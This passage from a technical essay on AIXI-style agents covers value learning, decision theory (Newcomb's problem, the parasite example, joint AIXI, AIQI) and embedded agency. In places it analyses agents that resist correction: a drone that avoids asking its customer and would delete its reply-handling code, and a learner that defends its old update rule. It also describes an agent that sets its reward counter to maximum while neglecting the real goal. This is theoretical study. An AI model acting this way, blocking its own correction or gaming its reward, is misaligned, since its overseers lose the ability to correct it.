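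Learning is at risk for the same reason. Suppose the sandwich drone starts with the fixed utility function $0.6\,u_{\text{home}}+0.4\,u_{\text{work}}$, and its program replaces this function whenever the customer replies. A realistic drone judges the future by the function it has now. If it asks, it will deliver to the home with probability 0.58 and to work with probability 0.42. It values this at $0.58\times0.6+0.42\times0.4$, or about 0.52, whereas it values flying straight to the home at 0.6. So the drone won't ask, and if it can, it will delete the part of its program that responds to replies. This is the careless version of the cake problem, caused here by the same feature that keeps the agent's goal stable.

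The value learner avoids this problem because its learning happens inside a fixed utility function. A realistic agent with the utility function $\bar u$ values asking at 0.9 and will protect its ability to learn from the reply. This seems the best way to combine the two halves of the theory, but it moves the problem to the rule $P(u\mid h)$. If the designers later discover they should have trusted the tips instead of the messages, the drone will defend the old rule as firmly as the lamp-keeper defends its lamp. It accepts correction only from what the rule already treats as evidence.

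An agent can also become unable to learn from correction even if its goal doesn't change. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a self-modifying agent by what it can represent, how it updates, and which changes to itself it accepts, among other things. A change to any of these may improve the agent's performance now but weaken the effect of later feedback, because the agent can no longer generalise from a limited number of corrections. The theorem about realistic agents gives little assurance against such a change, since it may well be optimal by $u_1$.

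*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) proposes giving an agent higher-level goals about how its goals should develop, so that they either stabilize or keep changing slowly. Among other tools, it uses the contraction mapping theorem. If every revision shrinks the distance between any two possible goals by at least a fixed factor, repeated revisions lead to the same end point from any starting goal. With a factor of one half, ten revisions leave about a thousandth of the original distance. A badly chosen first goal would then matter less, but the end point would depend on the revision rule, and the theorem does not guarantee that this end point is good.

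## Changing how the agent's own actions enter the calculation

A realistic agent predicts how a changed version of itself would act. AIXI can't make this prediction, because its equation has probabilities for percepts but none for actions. The agent chooses its actions freely, and the programs in $\xi$ take those actions as inputs and compute only percepts.

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two machines, each with a work tape that the other can't access. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him.

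A robot's processor, however, is part of the world that its camera films. A program in $\xi$ can represent a broken arm by ignoring the commands sent to the arm. But no program can represent a magnet that changes the robot's decisions, because the program receives those decisions as inputs and doesn't compute them. At most, it can represent a world that garbles the robot's commands. The later maxima in the equation still assume that AIXI itself will make every later choice optimally.

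### Treating an action as evidence

The alternative is to treat actions as random events and calculate what to expect given that the agent acts in a certain way. Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI contains a mixture of this kind. Wyeth and Hutter say it can be viewed as an attempt to account in advance for the agent's intended later actions. They also report, as an unpublished result, that this mixture violates the inequality that defines a semimeasure for environments.

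*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) avoids this problem by starting from a known environment $\mu$ with a hidden state $s$, which can influence both what the agent does and what it perceives. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem. The agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains \$1,000. A predictor has already put \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

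Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Evidential decision theory treats the agent's choice as evidence about the opaque box, so taking one box is worth \$990,000 and taking both is worth \$11,000. Causal decision theory keeps the agent's belief about the box fixed because the choice can't change its contents. If the agent thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, taking one box is worth \$500,000 and taking both is worth \$501,000.

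With these sums, the evidential agent takes one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues argue that similar situations are common, for instance when employers predict whether an employee is trustworthy, and that a predictor with access to an AI's source code could be far more accurate.

AIXI doesn't fit clearly into either camp. If it plays Newcomb's problem many times and tries both options, a short program that pays a million whenever the agent takes one box will fit its history well, and AIXI will take one box. But if the agent sees inside the box before choosing, no program in $\xi$ can make that percept depend on the later choice, so AIXI treats the contents as fixed and takes both boxes.

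### One action or the whole policy

In a life of several cycles, each rule calculates the value of a policy in the same way,

$$V^\pi(h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_{e_t}P(e_t)\,\bigl[u(e_t)+V^\pi(h_{<t}a_te_t)\bigr]$$

where $u(e_t)$ is the utility of a single percept, the policy $\pi$ picks the later actions, and the value is zero after the last cycle $m$. The rules differ only in the probability $P(e_t)$:

| Rule | Probability of the next percept | Belief about the hidden state |
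|---|---|---|
| Causal | $\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t},\text{do}(a_t))$ | $\mu(s\mid h_{<t})$ |
| Action-evidential | $\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ | $\mu(s\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ |
| Policy-evidential | $\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t},\pi_{t:m})$ | $\mu(s\mid h_{<t},\pi_{t:m})$ |

The "do" operator sets the action from outside, which cuts the link between the hidden state and the action. The policy-evidential rule conditions on $\pi_{t:m}$, the agent's complete plan up to cycle $m$, including what it would do after percepts that may never arrive. The causal rule has only one version, since Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same prediction as intervening on the next action, because an intervention provides no evidence about the hidden state.

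All three rules disagree in an example about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Half of all agents carry it. An agent can first see a doctor, which lowers its utility by 4 and removes any risk of illness. Untreated carriers fall ill and lose 10. An untreated agent meets a kitten with probability 1 if it is healthy and 0.2 if it is a carrier. Petting the kitten adds 1. The agent believes that carriers pet it with probability 0.8 and healthy agents with probability 0.2.

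| Rule | With a kitten | Value without the doctor | Value with the doctor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Pet | −4.40 | −4 | Doctor |
| Action-evidential | Don't pet | −4.29 | −4 | Doctor |
| Policy-evidential | Don't pet | −3.55 | −4 | No doctor |

Both evidential agents leave the kitten alone because petting it would be evidence that they have the parasite. The action-evidential agent considers this evidence only once it meets the kitten, while the policy-evidential agent does so from the start. Because the policy-evidential agent knows that it wouldn't pet a kitten, it concludes that it is probably healthy and doesn't pay to see the doctor. If every agent followed the policy-evidential rule, nobody would see the doctor, half would fall ill, and the average utility would be −5. Under either of the other rules, it would be −4.

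The value of −3.55 also depends on an irrelevant detail. A carrier that falls ill without meeting a kitten still has to choose between two actions in the second cycle. The choice has no effect, and the calculation gives each action a probability of one half. If the ill agent instead took one of them 90% of the time, staying away from the doctor would be worth −4.87 under a policy that specifies that action and −1.30 under a policy that specifies the other. The second value is higher because planning an action that ill agents seldom take counts as evidence of not being ill. Everitt and colleagues consider a similar trick, in which an agent plans improbable actions for rainy days to make rain less likely. They reply that most such plans are not time consistent, because the agent would usually prefer a different action once it rained. That reply doesn't apply when the later action makes no difference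 to the agent.

### What each rule costs

Evidential agents may avoid free information. If the agent in Newcomb's problem can look into the opaque box first, it knows it will take both boxes after seeing what is inside. Looking is worth \$501,000 to the action-evidential agent and not looking is worth \$990,000, so it would pay up to \$489,000 to keep the box closed.

The causal agent pays for a different reason. Suppose that, before the prediction, it can buy a contract for \$300,000 that fines it \$2,000 for taking both boxes. With the contract, it will take one box, the predictor will foresee this, and the agent will end up with \$700,000. Without the contract, it expects \$501,000. So it buys the contract, although an evidential agent would take one box without one.

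Everitt and colleagues judge a rule by how much utility it yields. They accept neither the causal rule nor the evidential rules as the final answer, because the causal rule does badly in the Newcomb problems and the evidential rules do badly with the parasite. They add that none of their agents models an environment that really contains the agent. For example, if an agent plays against a copy of its own program, their causal graphs leave out the link between the two decisions because it is logical, not causal.

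All three rules still sum the utilities of single percepts over a fixed lifetime, and change only the expectation. The causal rule also requires the designer to decide which uncertainty belongs to the hidden state and which is chance. Two models can assign the same probabilities to every action and percept but divide the uncertainty differently, and the causal agent may then act differently under each. No percept can be evidence for one model over the other, so this choice meets the test for value judgements and belongs on the list.

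### Joint AIXI

An agent that doesn't know its environment needs a prior over its own behaviour as well. Wyeth and Hutter define joint AIXI, whose hypotheses predict complete histories, including the agent's actions. Let $\xi_J$ be the universal mixture of these hypotheses. When the agent considers the action $a_t$, a hypothesis $\nu$ has the weight

$$w_\nu(h_{<t}a_t)=w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi_J(h_{<t}a_t)}$$

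A hypothesis therefore gains weight if it predicted the action that the agent is considering. This makes joint AIXI an action-evidential agent.

Suppose one cycle is left in the earlier example with worlds A and B, which have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. L gives a reward of 1 in A and nothing in B, while R gives nothing in A and 3 in B. AIXI values L at 0.8 and R at 0.6, so it takes L. Now let the hypotheses also predict the agent's action. A assigns R a probability of 0.25, and B assigns it 0.9.

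| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the agent takes L | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| If the agent takes R | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.42 |

Joint AIXI takes R. The rewards and the predictions about percepts are unchanged, and only the agent's beliefs about itself are new. If the prior treats the agent's policy and the environment as independent, the difference from AIXI largely disappears, because the resulting mixture matches AIXI's $\xi$ up to a constant factor.

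Joint AIXI keeps the reward sum and the horizon but loses a guarantee about learning. AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can produce, so possibly none of them describes how the agent really acts. Wyeth and Hutter have no useful guarantees about the actions, so they assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

They then consider perhaps the simplest interactive world, one that returns the agent's latest action, 0 or 1, as its reward. AIXI's $\xi$ contains this world, so whatever the agent does, the probability that $\xi$ gives to all the correct rewards together never falls below the world's prior weight. Under joint AIXI's mixture, this probability falls to zero along some infinite sequence of actions, because the predictor keeps giving too much probability to the next reward differing from the action just taken. Such a sequence can't be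 computable, but a person watching would see at once that each reward copies the action before it.

It is less clear what this implies about joint AIXI as an agent, since its own policy may never choose those actions. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

Normalising the joint mixture partly fixes the problem. In any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, the probability that the normalised predictor assigns to the correct next percept approaches 1, for every sequence of actions. Whether something similar holds in noisy environments is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely. As before, a normalised agent ignores any risk of death that the missing probability represents.

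In an aside, they describe another mixture. It first turns each joint hypothesis into an environment, using the hypothesis's predictions for percepts given actions, and then averages these environments. Up to a constant factor, it gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as either AIXI's $\xi$ or joint AIXI's predictor. It allows for evidential links between actions and the world, but a hypothesis gains weight only by predicting percepts well. This mixture looks like the better starting point for a designer who wants to keep AIXI's guarantees, though nobody has shown how an agent that uses it would behave.

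### Agents that expect others to act as they do

The learning problem arises because joint AIXI lies outside its own class of hypotheses. An agent has a grain of truth if its beliefs give some weight to the process that produces the history, including its own choices. Researchers have achieved this by giving an AIXI variant a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. The variant can then be one of its own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which is a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself. The agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to its own program.

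*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on this construction. Its agents hold beliefs about "universes", each describing the agent and its surroundings together, and they predict their own next action as well as their next percept. They reason evidentially, which matters most when other agents resemble them.

In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent, each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 4 and the other receives 0. A causal agent defects, because defecting brings 1 more than cooperating whatever its copy does. If the agent instead thinks that its copy will make the same choice with probability $q$, cooperating is worth $3q$ and defecting is worth $q+4(1-q)=4-3q$, so the agent cooperates if $q$ is above 2/3.

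The agent's utility function hasn't changed. It still counts only the agent's own reward, not its copy's. A designer who sees the agent cooperate can't conclude that it cares about others, and it will defect against an agent it considers unlike itself.

How similar the agent believes others are to itself depends on its prior. A universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents of equal complexity, because the program needs to contain the shared part only once. If each agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, the description with two copies may be nearly 1,000 bits shorter. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that under a Solomonoff prior, the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other, and concludes that reasoning from similarity is part of Occam's razor rather than an extra assumption. But Occam's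 razor was already one of AIXI's value judgements, and in this framework it also influences whom the agent cooperates with.

If the agents have a grain of truth, their predictions converge to the truth and their behaviour approaches what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. These include beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others, which the agents can test only on the actions they actually take. Two copies that always defect learn that defection is matched, but never find out whether cooperation would be too. A low initial $q$ can therefore keep them defecting permanently, much as a dogmatic prior keeps AIXI from trying the action that would refute it. The paper also defines a stronger embedded equilibrium based on the true similarities between the agents, but its convergence guarantee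 covers only the subjective kind.

### Predicting the return itself

The agents described so far predict percepts and calculate value from them. *A Model-Free Universal AI* introduces AIQI, which leaves out the environment and predicts the value directly. Its target is the return, the discounted reward over the next $H$ cycles:

$$R_{t,H}=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

AIQI rounds this number down to a multiple of $1/M$ and calls the result $z_t$. Its predictor $\psi$ is a Bayesian mixture of rules that give a probability to each possible $z$ after a history and an action. The estimated value of an action is

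$$\hat Q(h_{<t},a_t)=\sum_z z\,\psi(z\mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but in a fraction $\tau$ of cycles it picks an action at random. A return is known only after $H$ cycles, so AIQI rotates through at least $H$ predictors, each of which receives a new return only when its turn comes again.

AIQI doesn't treat an action in itself as evidence, because it changes the weights of its rules only when a return arrives. But the return covers cycles in which the agent will act again, so it reflects what the agent will do, including its random actions. Suppose a bridge with five steps leads to a reward of 1 and a safe detour leads to 0.9. At every step on the bridge, one of the two actions is a fatal fall. An agent with $\tau=0.1$ picks the fall by accident with probability 0.05 per step, so it gets across with probability 0.77. If we ignore the discount,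 AIXI takes the bridge, since it expects to choose correctly every time. AIQI, once its predictions are accurate, takes the detour, which is the better choice for an agent that sometimes acts at random.

AIQI keeps several of AIXI's value choices. It maximises rewards between 0 and 1 with a geometric discount, and its environments never stop producing percepts, so death has to be modelled as a state with reward 0 forever. It also adds three more choices. With $\gamma=0.95$, ignoring everything after 90 cycles changes the return by at most 0.01. With $M=100$, the agent treats a certain return of 0.501 and a certain return of 0.509 as equal. $\tau$ sets how often the agent risks an irreversible mistake. If one of ten actions is fatal and always available, an agent with $\tau=0.01$ has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 cycles, even if it never chooses the fatal action on purpose.

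In return, *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves a guarantee that AIXI lacks. For any small $\varepsilon$, suitable settings ensure that AIQI's value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value in every environment for which it has a grain of truth. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can do this for every computable environment if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/4. Like BayesExp, AIQI can satisfy this guarantee while stuck in a trap. AIQI may do badly after a history that some other policy produced, whereas AIXI learns to act well after such a history if any agent can.

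AIQI is worse than Hibbard's and Mennen's utility functions for a designer who cares about the lamp itself rather than its picture. Those functions locate the lamp in a model of the world, and AIQI has no such model. Its rules predict a number that must be calculable from the percepts of the last $H$ cycles.

### An agent made of bits in its world

A more drastic proposal removes the boundary between agent and world. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring introduced it in 2012 as space-time embedded intelligence, with several degrees of embedding. In the most extreme version, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe.

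The next step of the universe's computation may overwrite such an agent's percepts, actions or goal. The theorem that realistic agents preserve their utility functions doesn't cover such changes. The utility function therefore has to be a standard that someone outside the agent applies to what happens after the agent's bits are in place.

Suppose a designer can write 1,000 bits on the tape and scores the outcome by how long a lamp stays lit. One string might be a program that guards the lamp for years. Another might jam the switch on and vanish two cycles later. If the lamp stays lit equally long in both cases, the two strings get the same score, even though the second never had a lasting goal. A third string might set its internal reward counter to the maximum but leave the lamp dark, which makes it worthless by the designer's measure.

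This makes the designer's utility the one that counts, but the designer must still make all of AIXI's other choices: a prior over universes, a horizon, an attitude to risk, and a way to find the lamp in an arbitrary computation. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the extreme version seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. The designer who compares the strings is also outside the tape, although any real designer is part of the same universe as the lamp.
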